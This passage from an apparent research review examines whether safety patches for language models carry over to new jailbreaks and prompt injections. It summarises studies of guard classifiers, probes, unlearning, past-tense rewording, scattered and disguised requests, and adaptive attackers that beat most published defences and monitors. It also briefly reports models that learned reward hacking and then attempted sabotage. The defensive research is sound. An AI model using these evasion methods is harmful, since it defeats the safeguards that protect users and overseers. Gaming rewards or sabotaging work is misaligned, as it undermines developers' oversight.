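| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% |

The drop is real for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts, and it did about equally poorly on both sets of harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's gap is small, but it caught only about half the harmful prompts in each set, and in 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

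Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to contamination, meaning that its training data included the public prompts. Young suspects this but says that the test cannot prove it. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them put a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting, while many of the public ones state their aim openly. Young wrote the new prompts and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is far too small to explain a 57-point drop but large enough to make the order of the best guards on those prompts uncertain. A third set, newly written in the style of the public prompts, would help to separate memorisation from difficulty.

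### Reading the model's internal activity

A guard can also be a probe, a small classifier that, like Fomin's, works from a language model's internal activity as the model reads a prompt. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces this activity anyway. A probe might also generalise better than a text classifier, since the model may recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

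Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this with probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini models. Most of the probes were trained on data that included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts, known jailbreaks, or attacks that another model had worked into a story. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed.

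| Classifier | Short attacks | Very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks worked into stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaging over the whole prompt | 14% | 99% | 70% | 48% |
| Redesigned probe, using the most suspicious passage | 9% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 9% | 6% | 9% | 21% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole text, so a short harmful request among a lot of harmless code barely changed the result. The redesigned probe scores every run of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the highest score, so it worked on long prompts without being trained on any. Kramár and colleagues trained another probe directly on long prompts, which missed only 1% of the long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train.

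The redesign did little to improve detection of attacks worked into stories. One alternative probe missed only 4% of these but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues call the story-based set "adaptive red teaming", but a language model wrote each attack in a single attempt. An attacker who could learn from the probe's responses might evade it more often.

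Of the three classifiers in the table, the full language model missed the fewest story-based attacks, but running it on every prompt is expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error overlapped. They concluded that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

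### Starting from a written policy

The patches in RapidResponseBench start from recorded attacks. A developer can instead start from a description of what the model should not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that does this. Its "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

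A language model writes requests and answers for each category on the list. The developers translate and reword these, disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, and train two classifiers on the results, one to check inputs and one to check outputs. The output classifier examines the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. It may catch an unfamiliar attack without recognising the technique, if the harmful answer is readable.

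Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from its training data. It blocked more than 95% of them, while the unguarded model blocked 14%. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and by more for questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds using a larger collection of jailbreaks that included these attempts, so the attacks were not completely unseen. That probably made little difference, since it let them adjust only two numbers. They also found that training on more kinds of disguise generally improved detection, much as the imitations did for Peng and colleagues.

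About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, with up to $15,000 on offer. They were looking for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. The participants never attacked the improved version.

Two kinds of attack got past this design in later testing. One splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a longer text. The other makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that the answer makes sense only to someone who has seen the question. These attacks also weaken the model's reasoning, because it has to work through the disguise. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

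*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response to the new attacks. The company replaced its separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, rather than adding examples of the attacks to the training data. Anthropic reused the type of classifier that had previously checked inputs, with no special training for the new task. Two later systems reduced the computation needed for the check, the first by adding a small classifier that screens all traffic, and the second by using a probe instead of the small classifier.

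Anthropic then paid people to attack each version. The table shows how many serious jailbreaks they found, meaning those that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals of user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
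| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate of serious jailbreaks was less than half that of the older design, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally secure and every attempt were independent, the newer one would do at least this well by chance about 25% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and under the same assumptions they would do at least this well by chance about 4% of the time. Even the 4% figure probably overstates the evidence that the newer systems are more secure, because attempts by the same person are not independent, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

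Cunningham and colleagues also tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, using only attackers whose work had never been in the classifiers' training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got through. Separating the data by attacker means fewer test attacks are near-duplicates of training examples, although two people may still have used the same strategy. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, whereas the harmless long prompts in Google's tests averaged more than 900,000. The 1.4% figure therefore doesn't show that the probe would avoid the failure on long prompts that Kramár and colleagues found.

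The result of such a test also depends on who the attackers are. In the paid programme, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the system with a small and a larger classifier. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

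## Does fine-tuning a model on observed attacks protect it from other attacks?

Fine-tuning on recorded attacks usually stops the same strategy when attackers use it for new requests, but its effect on other strategies varies widely. In one experiment, two methods trained models on the same 100 harmful requests but penalised different things. One lowered the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks only modestly, while the other cut it from over 70% to under 10%.

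### What the training optimises

A fine-tuning patch uses the same two-part penalty as the model's original refusal training, but recorded attacks replace or supplement the plain harmful requests. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines each part as an average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the desired reply. If the model has a 1% chance of refusing one attack and a 90% chance of refusing another, the penalties are 4.6 and 0.1, so training mostly changes the model's response to the attack that still succeeds.

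This penalty doesn't measure how the model handles attacks outside the training data, so it falls just as far whether the model has learned to recognise harm or a turn of phrase.

Unlearning adds a penalty on the harmful answer itself. Attackers can word a request in countless ways, but most successful attacks on a given topic produce similar answers, so making those answers improbable might work against many attacks at once. Each training example therefore needs a harmful reply as well as a refusal. In the version that Zhang and colleagues call Safe Unlearning, the extra term simplifies to

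L_harm = the average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability of the harmful reply under the patched model divided by its probability under the original one, and β is a positive constant. Before training, r is 1 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. As the harmful reply becomes less probable, r approaches zero and so does the penalty. The pressure on the model then fades, which limits the damage to its other abilities.

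### Requests in the past tense

Models that reliably refuse plain requests can comply after a trivial change of wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. These rewordings were unseen variants of the plain requests that developers train models to refuse. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, and with 57% when each was reworded once. When each was reworded 20 times, GPT-4o complied with at least one version of 88% of the requests. With 20 rewordings, compliance rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

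Earlier patches gave little protection against requests reworded in the past tense. R2D2's developers had trained the model against attacks that append an optimised string of characters, but not against past-tense rewording. It complied with 23% of the requests before they were reworded and 98% after.

OpenAI's models show that a developer can block one attack while another still works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested strings optimised for a different model on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. By the same judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests to the older model but only 1% of requests to the newer one. The past-tense attack's success rate rose from 47% on the older model to 65% on the newer one.

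Andriushchenko and Flammarion then patched GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests with a refusal, mixed in ordinary conversations, and tested the patched model on rewordings of the other 50 requests. They kept the refusals the same and varied the number of ordinary conversations from roughly 900 to 19,000.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Attack success, best of 20 rewordings | Refusals of borderline harmless prompts |
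|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked on new requests that used the same strategy. None of the 50 attacks succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. However, the fine-tuning mixtures that nearly eliminated the attack made the model refuse at least seven times as many harmless prompts as before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off. They did not test the patched model on other rewordings, such as questions about the future, which had worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmless prompts also matched the harmful ones by topic, not tense, so the test could not measure whether the model had begun to refuse innocent questions about history.

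*Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* did test a patch on related disguises. In a language game, the user and the model alter their words according to an agreed rule. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B refused harmful requests in the games it had trained on but still failed to recognise such requests in games it had not seen. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard classifier did well on similarly modest changes, perhaps partly because it had learned from varied imitations of each strategy.

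### Training on harmful answers instead of attacks

Zhang and colleagues gave unlearning a harder test. They trained on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested on another 100. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations, but no jailbreaks. The table shows how often attacks using the 100 test requests succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | No patch | Trained to refuse | Safe Unlearning |
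|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Ten hand-written jailbreaks | 68% | 54% | 1% |
| Automated prompt search (AutoDAN) | 91% | 78% | 1% |
| Optimised string of characters (GCG) | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Every jailbreak in this table belongs to an unseen family. Three of them, AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR, also adjust their prompts to the model under attack, which makes them simple adaptive attacks. Across the six rows, the average success rate fell from 71% to 62% with refusal training and to 3% with Safe Unlearning. On a second model, Mistral 7B, it fell from 81% to 62% with refusal training and to 6% with Safe Unlearning.

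The patch worked about as well on new requests as on the 100 used in training, for which attacks on the two patched models succeeded about 4% of the time. It also made harmful answers to the new requests much less likely. Zhang and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. For harmful answers to requests outside the training set, Llama's perplexity was 1.7 before the patch, 1.7 after refusal training, and about 590,000 after Safe Unlearning. Refusal training had therefore taught the model to refuse certain prompts, but once an attack got past the refusal, the harmful answer was as likely as before.

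Several features of the experiment probably make the patch look better than it is. The unpatched models had been fine-tuned on ordinary conversations to make the comparison fair, but such training can itself weaken a model's refusals. An automatic classifier judged the replies. The patch also made Llama refuse 30% of 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, up from 4%, although Mistral's rate rose only from 3% to 7%. Circuit Breaker, a related method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts on a harmful answer, gave Llama similar protection with only 5% over-refusal, so unlearning did not have to cause such a high rate.

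The attacks that still worked tended to involve open-ended requests, such as a request for a persuasive post against a group of people. Training can make it hard for a model to produce the particular facts needed in instructions for a dangerous device, but a hateful essay draws on general knowledge and writing skill, which the model also needs for harmless work.

### Thirty examples and one kind of attack

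*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for transfer with even less data. Its method selects a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and multiplies each one's output by a factor computed from the prompt. This strengthens some heads and weakens others. It is not fine-tuning in the ordinary sense, because the model's weights stay fixed and only the added factors change, but the training minimises the same kind of penalty. The desired replies are the model's own refusals for harmful prompts and its own earlier answers for harmless ones.

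In the main experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained the add-on with 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, split equally between plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Across five open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemma 3 27B, the patched versions rejected 96.58% of 2,115 new harmful prompts covering nine kinds of attack. When all 15 harmful training prompts were plain requests, the patched versions rejected 96.44%, a difference of about 15 prompts out of more than 10,000.

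Those percentages make the improvement look larger than it was, since the unpatched models already rejected 71% of the prompts. The patch trained on plain requests lowered the attack success rate from 29% to 4%, which is still a large reduction, and all eight kinds of jailbreak in its test were unseen families. The main version's test was easier. Six of its nine attack types were absent from training, but five of those six use the model's internal calculations to search for strings or prompts, as GCG does, so they are closer to unseen variants than to unseen families.

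The average also hides differences between attacks. The figures below are means over the five models, for the version trained only on plain requests.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 10% | 1% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 43% | 6% |
| GCG, fixed prompts | 30% | 4% |
| GCG, optimised against the patched model | 30% | 11% |
| PAIR, fixed prompts | 51% | 6% |
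| PAIR, revised against the patched model | 51% | 18% |

Attacks from unseen families succeeded much less often after the patch, but their success rate rose somewhat when they could adapt to it. On DeepSeek 7B, which had the weakest result, both adaptive attacks still succeeded 28% to 29% of the time.

Varied training data made almost no difference here, although it helped the guard classifiers built by Peng and colleagues and by Anthropic. Training on hand-written jailbreaks alone gave the highest rejection rate, 98.3%. This may be because a guard classifier has to learn what attacks look like, whereas this patch only has to make a model use a refusal it has already learned. If so, the result would not carry over to a topic the model had never learned to refuse, such as the territorial misinformation in Sangfor's record.

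The patch did little damage to ordinary use. The models gave helpful answers to 98.5% of everyday requests, down from 99.1%, and refused 10.3% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, up from 8.6%.

Obidov and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples. This raised the rejection rate to 96.1%, close to the rate for their own method, but the share of everyday requests that got a helpful answer fell to 25%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, four of the five models dropped to about 24%, roughly what guessing would score, so they had stopped complying with attacks because the training had broken them. Zhang and colleagues' refusal training, which included 1,000 ordinary conversations, left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Fifteen harmless examples are probably too few to preserve a model's abilities when training can change all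 of its weights, although the two studies also differed in their models and training settings.

### A learned prefix

The prefix patch by Arif and colleagues, which is 50 trained vectors long, also leaves the weights alone. A developer who has access to a safer model can train the prefix to imitate it. In the first stage, the patched model learns to reproduce the safer model's refusals. The second stage uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the unpatched model, with the penalty

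−log σ(β · (g_safe − g_unsafe))

Here g is the logarithm of a reply's probability after the patch divided by its probability before, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the patch makes the safe reply more probable relative to the unsafe one. Arif and colleagues found that for toxic language, the first stage alone produced fluent text that was hardly safer, while the second alone produced safer text that was garbled.

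The refusal patch cut the share of HarmBench requests that produced unsafe replies from 68–70% to 0% on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had first made all three models too compliant. Each model received 320 requests, apparently without any jailbreak added. A written instruction to be safe lowered the share only to 28–57%.

This test uses fresh requests and is much easier than those set by Zhang and Obidov. It included no harmless prompts, so a prefix that made the model refuse everything would have scored equally well. The replies of the patched model and the safer model had the same average perplexity to four decimal places, which would make sense if both gave the same stock refusal to nearly every request. In a separate test with adaptive attacks, the patched models did about as well as the safer model they had imitated, while the unpatched ones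 failed completely.

### From one kind of harm to another

Arif and colleagues trained other prefixes against toxic language and gender bias. The toxicity prefix carried over well to a different set of prompts. On Llama 2 7B, it cut the share of those prompts that drew at least one toxic reply from 84% to 6%.

The toxicity prefix did not reduce bias. In a test of both problems together, it cut the share of prompts with a toxic reply from 100% to 43%, but the share of sentences with gendered words rose from 66% to 70%. The bias prefix removed both gendered words and toxic replies almost entirely, but its output became highly repetitive. Another model with a bias prefix answered two different prompts about a friend's tastes with nearly the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travel. Because of this repetition, Arif and colleagues did not count the bias prefix's drop in toxicity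 as transfer.

A second patch can also weaken the first. Training the toxicity prefix further to reduce bias raised the share of prompts with a toxic reply from 43% back up to 58%, even though half the new training data repeated the old toxicity examples. Averaging the two separately trained prefixes returned the share to 100%. Sangfor's rule that an update may lose no more than five points on any earlier threat is designed to catch this kind of decline.

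Safety training can also fail to generalise from one setting to another. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave more generally, for instance by attempting sabotage. After Anthropic gave them safety training on ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved when they worked as agents. A developer who had tested only in chat would have concluded that the problem was fixed. The result does not fit any of the five levels of test, because no attacker was involved. Making the safety training more varied was one of the remedies that worked.

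### Old attacks on new releases

Developers rarely publish what they changed between two releases, but outsiders can check whether attacks on one release work on the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, did this for four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. An automated search generated attacks on each model, altered and recombined them, and kept the best one for every combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model, then replayed the attacks it kept on the other three generations.

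Attacks evolved against Gemma 1 succeeded on it 21% of the time. The equivalent rates were 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4. On any other generation, the attacks succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Google may have patched the old attacks and the search may have found new ones, but these rates alone don't establish that.

The replays in the other direction are evidence against that reading. Attacks evolved on later generations got harmful replies from Gemma 1 only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, and Google could not have patched Gemma 1 against attacks on models that did not yet exist. Most of the attacks seem to have been fitted to one model and would have failed on any other. They did worse than asking outright on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and at best slightly better on Gemma 1. Plain HarmBench requests, with no attack search, succeeded 5.2% of the time against Gemma 1, 11.3%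 against Gemma 3 and 4.6% against Gemma 4, while attacks carried over from other generations managed at most 7.9%, 6.7% and 2.8%. A developer who sees jailbreaks that worked on an older model fail on a new one therefore learns little about whether any patch worked.

The measured transfer rates depend heavily on what counts as success. An earlier version of Mitra's study counted every reply that was not a refusal, which made the rates 6 to 16 times as high, but many of those replies addressed the request without containing anything harmful. Even the stricter count relies on a small language model as judge. When a larger model reviewed 46 of the replies labelled harmful, it labelled 34 of them harmful too.

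Searching for new attacks on each model, which amounts to an automated adaptive attack, reveals more about that model than replaying existing attacks. The searches suggest that a newer release can be easier to break than the one before, since every search against Gemma 3 found more successful attacks than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, two equally vulnerable models would have non-overlapping results 10% of the time by chance, so Mitra claims no statistical significance. Gemma 3 was the first of the four models to accept images. Mitra suspects that this redesign disturbed earlier safety training, but could not rule out other changes in training or the model's greater ability as the cause.

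Gemma 4's recovery was uneven across topics. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime requests, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation. Google may have strengthened refusals topic by topic, which would produce this pattern. But Gemma 4 is also more than twice the size of the Gemma 3 model in the study, and the judges disagreed more often about misinformation than about cybercrime.

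## What happens when attackers adapt to the patch?

Attackers who can see how a patched system responds usually find a way past it, even when it resists nearly every attack in a fixed set of known attacks. Developers can make a model much harder to attack by generating new attacks throughout its training, but the protection still depends on how capable the attacker is.

### What attackers learn from replies

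When a patched system blocks a stored attack, the test moves on to the next one. A real attacker would use the system's reply to revise the attack, and this feedback can make the search much shorter. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is correct, a thief can open it in at most 40 tries. A model's replies are less informative than a click, but a partial answer or a stated reason for refusing helps the attacker decide what to change.

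Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this feedback helps attackers. They had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios, for example by trying to extract a password or to get a paper accepted on false grounds. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered the earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of them.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
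|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Extra attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing from them. To measure the effect of learning separately, Jain and colleagues gave two attackers 15 attempts each in three of the scenarios, but hid the earlier attempts and replies from one of them. The attacker that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none.

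Memory helps defenders too. In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 57% of contests against a defender with no memory, but in 31% when the defender could also see the earlier rounds. An attacker can often remove this advantage by opening a new conversation.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful sequences of attacks and replayed them. The replays succeeded 67% of the time on the model each sequence had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two. Similarly, Mitra found that most attacks evolved against one generation of Gemma failed on the others. Even on the original model, which nobody had patched, a third of the replays failed, partly because a model's replies vary and partly, perhaps, because the replay used a stricter definition of success. A developer who collected successful attacks, patched the model and replayed them could therefore see a large drop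 in the success rate that the patch did not cause.

### Twelve defences against determined attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

They used three automated methods. One used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

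The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based defences | Mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in material it reads | 96% |
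| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts on a harmful answer | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag injections with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Does the same, with training to reduce false alarms | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

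Fixed attacks had succeeded about 1% of the time against the prompt-based defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, so the defence can have lowered that attack's success rate by at most four percentage points.

Two of these defences had done well in weaker tests: Circuit Breakers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and Protect AI's detector on Akhi's encoded prompts. Those results were accurate for the attacks tested, but they did not predict what a stronger attacker could do. In the new test of Protect AI's detector, the attacker saw its confidence score after each attempt and could tell when it was getting closer to evading detection.

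The 100% for Circuit Breakers may be somewhat too high. Nasr and colleagues warn that when an attack is tuned against an automatic judge, the judge can record a success even though the model did not comply. The figures for MetaSecAlign and the detectors are more reliable because the test environment, AgentDojo, checks whether the agent actually took the forbidden action.

### Is this attacker too strong?

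Many real attackers have little computing power and can make only a few attempts. A company can suspend an account after a run of blocked requests, and someone who plants instructions in a web page may never see how an AI agent responded to them. A defence that fails against a large research team might still stop most attacks in practice.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of this. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one layer among several. But they argue that robustness testers should try as hard as possible to break the defence, because real attacks will differ from the recorded ones and defenders cannot assume they will resemble the training data.

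Their competition also suggests that computing power was not essential. The participants typed their attacks into a web page, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants as a group. However, there were hundreds of participants, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, so a lone attacker without that view would do worse.

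A single success rate at a large budget cannot settle this dispute, because it doesn't show how many attempts each success took. Suppose a patch raises the number of attempts an attacker typically needs from 5 to 500. With a budget of thousands of attempts, the success rate would be close to 100% both before and after the patch, yet the patch would stop most attackers who gave up after 50. Publishing the rate at several budgets, as Jain and colleagues did for their rounds, would show this difference.

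### Patches that held

Some narrow patches have survived adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. The attacker was a language model that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it held up, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. An attacker cannot persuade this code to make an exception, and the developer can specify exactly which secrets it should block. The same method is less suited to harmful answers in general because nobody can list them all.

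Jain and colleagues tested a patch that added one paragraph to the defender's instructions. The paragraph told the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. The attacker then worked on the patched model in six scenarios, and its overall success rate fell from 41% to 26%.

| What the attacker exploited | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of authority (two scenarios) | 23 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
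| Instructions hidden in the task's data (two scenarios) | 36 of 90 | 24 of 90 |
| Disclosure of a secret from the session (one scenario) | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The patch paragraph stopped the attacks that relied on false authority, which usually arrived as a late addition. It did not protect the password, which the model could reveal without any contradictory addition. The patch was narrow, but it kept stopping the attacks it covered even though the attacker could adapt. It might also make a model ignore genuine corrections that arrive late in a document, so a developer would need to test for that too.

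### Training on attacks that keep changing

Fine-tuning on a stored set of attacks means choosing the model's weights, θ, to

minimise the average over i of ℓ(θ; taskᵢ, attackᵢ)

where ℓ is the same kind of penalty as before. Once the model resists the stored attacks, it has almost nothing left to learn from them, even if a small change to any of them would still work.

Robust optimisation replaces the stored attack with the worst one available:

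minimise the average over tasks of [ the maximum over a in A of ℓ(θ; task, a) ]

In a min-max objective, the developer tries to minimise a penalty that the attacker tries to maximise using attacks from A, the set the developer wants to resist. Nobody can check every possible text, so developers approximate the maximum. An attacker searches for an attack that works on the current model, the developer trains the model on that attack, and the attacker searches again on the updated model.

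The method comes from image recognition, where attackers alter pictures slightly to fool a classifier. Nasr and colleagues recall that training on a fixed set of altered pictures quickly failed to protect against adaptive attacks. Generating new alterations during training gave meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of alteration used, and models could still develop robust overfitting.

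Language adds two difficulties. For pictures, A might contain every change too small for a person to notice, but there is no similar limit on the texts an attacker might write. The search may also miss the worst attack. If the attacker used in training is weak, the model learns to resist the attacks that attacker can find, which may be much weaker than the worst one.

### IH-Challenge: a fixed attacker and a learning defender

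OpenAI has used regenerated attacks to teach models the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instructions to follow when they conflict. The system prompt comes first, then the application developer, then the user, and finally text the model reads through its tools. A model that follows this rule ignores commands hidden in a web page.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks from simple rules, such as never revealing a certain PIN. Each task has a blank space for an attacker's message, which a language model without safety training fills. This model tests drafts on the current defender and revises them until it runs out of attempts. A short program checks whether the defender kept to the rule, so the attacker cannot win by fooling a judge. The attacking model never learns, but its attacks become harder to resist as the defender improves, because it keeps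 only what works on the latest version.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and report large gains against three held-out sources of attack: a strategy of impersonating a trusted source, a separately trained attacking model, and a stored set of human-written attacks. The table shows their results on other tests, with robustness scores converted to attack success rates where necessary.

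| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents | 56% | 0% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark | 12% | 9% |
| TensorTrust, attacks from an online game, against a developer's rule | 24% | 9% |
| People revising their attacks on the model | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The first two rows both measure resistance to injected instructions, but the improvements differ greatly. OpenAI's fixed set contains attacks like the one OpenAI demonstrated when it updated Atlas in December 2025, and the model stopped all of them. On the public benchmark, the model's failure rate fell by only a quarter.

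The last row is the best evidence that the training helped against a new, adaptive attacker. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. Attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task on the trained model, compared with 33 on the original, but succeeded about a third as often on the trained model. However, they attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on, so the experiment was a weaker test of how the model handles new situations than of how it handles new attackers.

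An attacker that kept learning made more progress. Guo and colleagues froze the trained defender and used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack it. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually throughout training. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the defender that checks each reply, slowed the climb considerably. On fixed attacks, the monitor had hardly seemed to justify the loss in ability, so a developer who ran only those tests might have discarded a useful safeguard.

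To prevent over-refusal, part of the training data consisted of harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and the model lost reward if it refused them. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score on harmless requests from 95% to 83%. Even with the tasks included, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66% after training, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists these declines under the heading "No capability regressions".

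### GPT-Red: an attacker that learns too

OpenAI then trained the attacker as well. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against a group of defenders that learned at the same time.

In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as leaking private data, and one place where it may insert text, such as an email or a search result. It tries drafts on the defender and submits a final version. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack succeeds, and the defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing every task. During training, GPT-Red's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block a strategy, then rose again when GPT-Red found another.

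Against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow type of attack, which would have given the defender little variety to learn from. Several defenders with different weaknesses forced the attacker to look for the weakness of each.

Wallace and colleagues also compared this method with simpler ones in a smaller experiment. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defenders on held-out tests of direct injection, where the attack comes in a user's or developer's message instead of in material that the model reads. This supports improving the attacker during training, at least when all the attackers come from the same developer.

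OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, the model it released, on attacks that GPT-Red generated after finishing its own training, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a very strong attacker, but not from one that was still improving in response to it.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Attacks disguised as the model's own reasoning | Below 10%, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
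| GPT-Red working on scenarios from a public competition | Below 4% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Recorded human attacks from the same competition | 0% |

The most striking figure, 0.05%, or about one success in 2,000 attempts, is also one of the narrowest. It covers only direct injections written by the attacker that had supplied GPT-5.6's training data.

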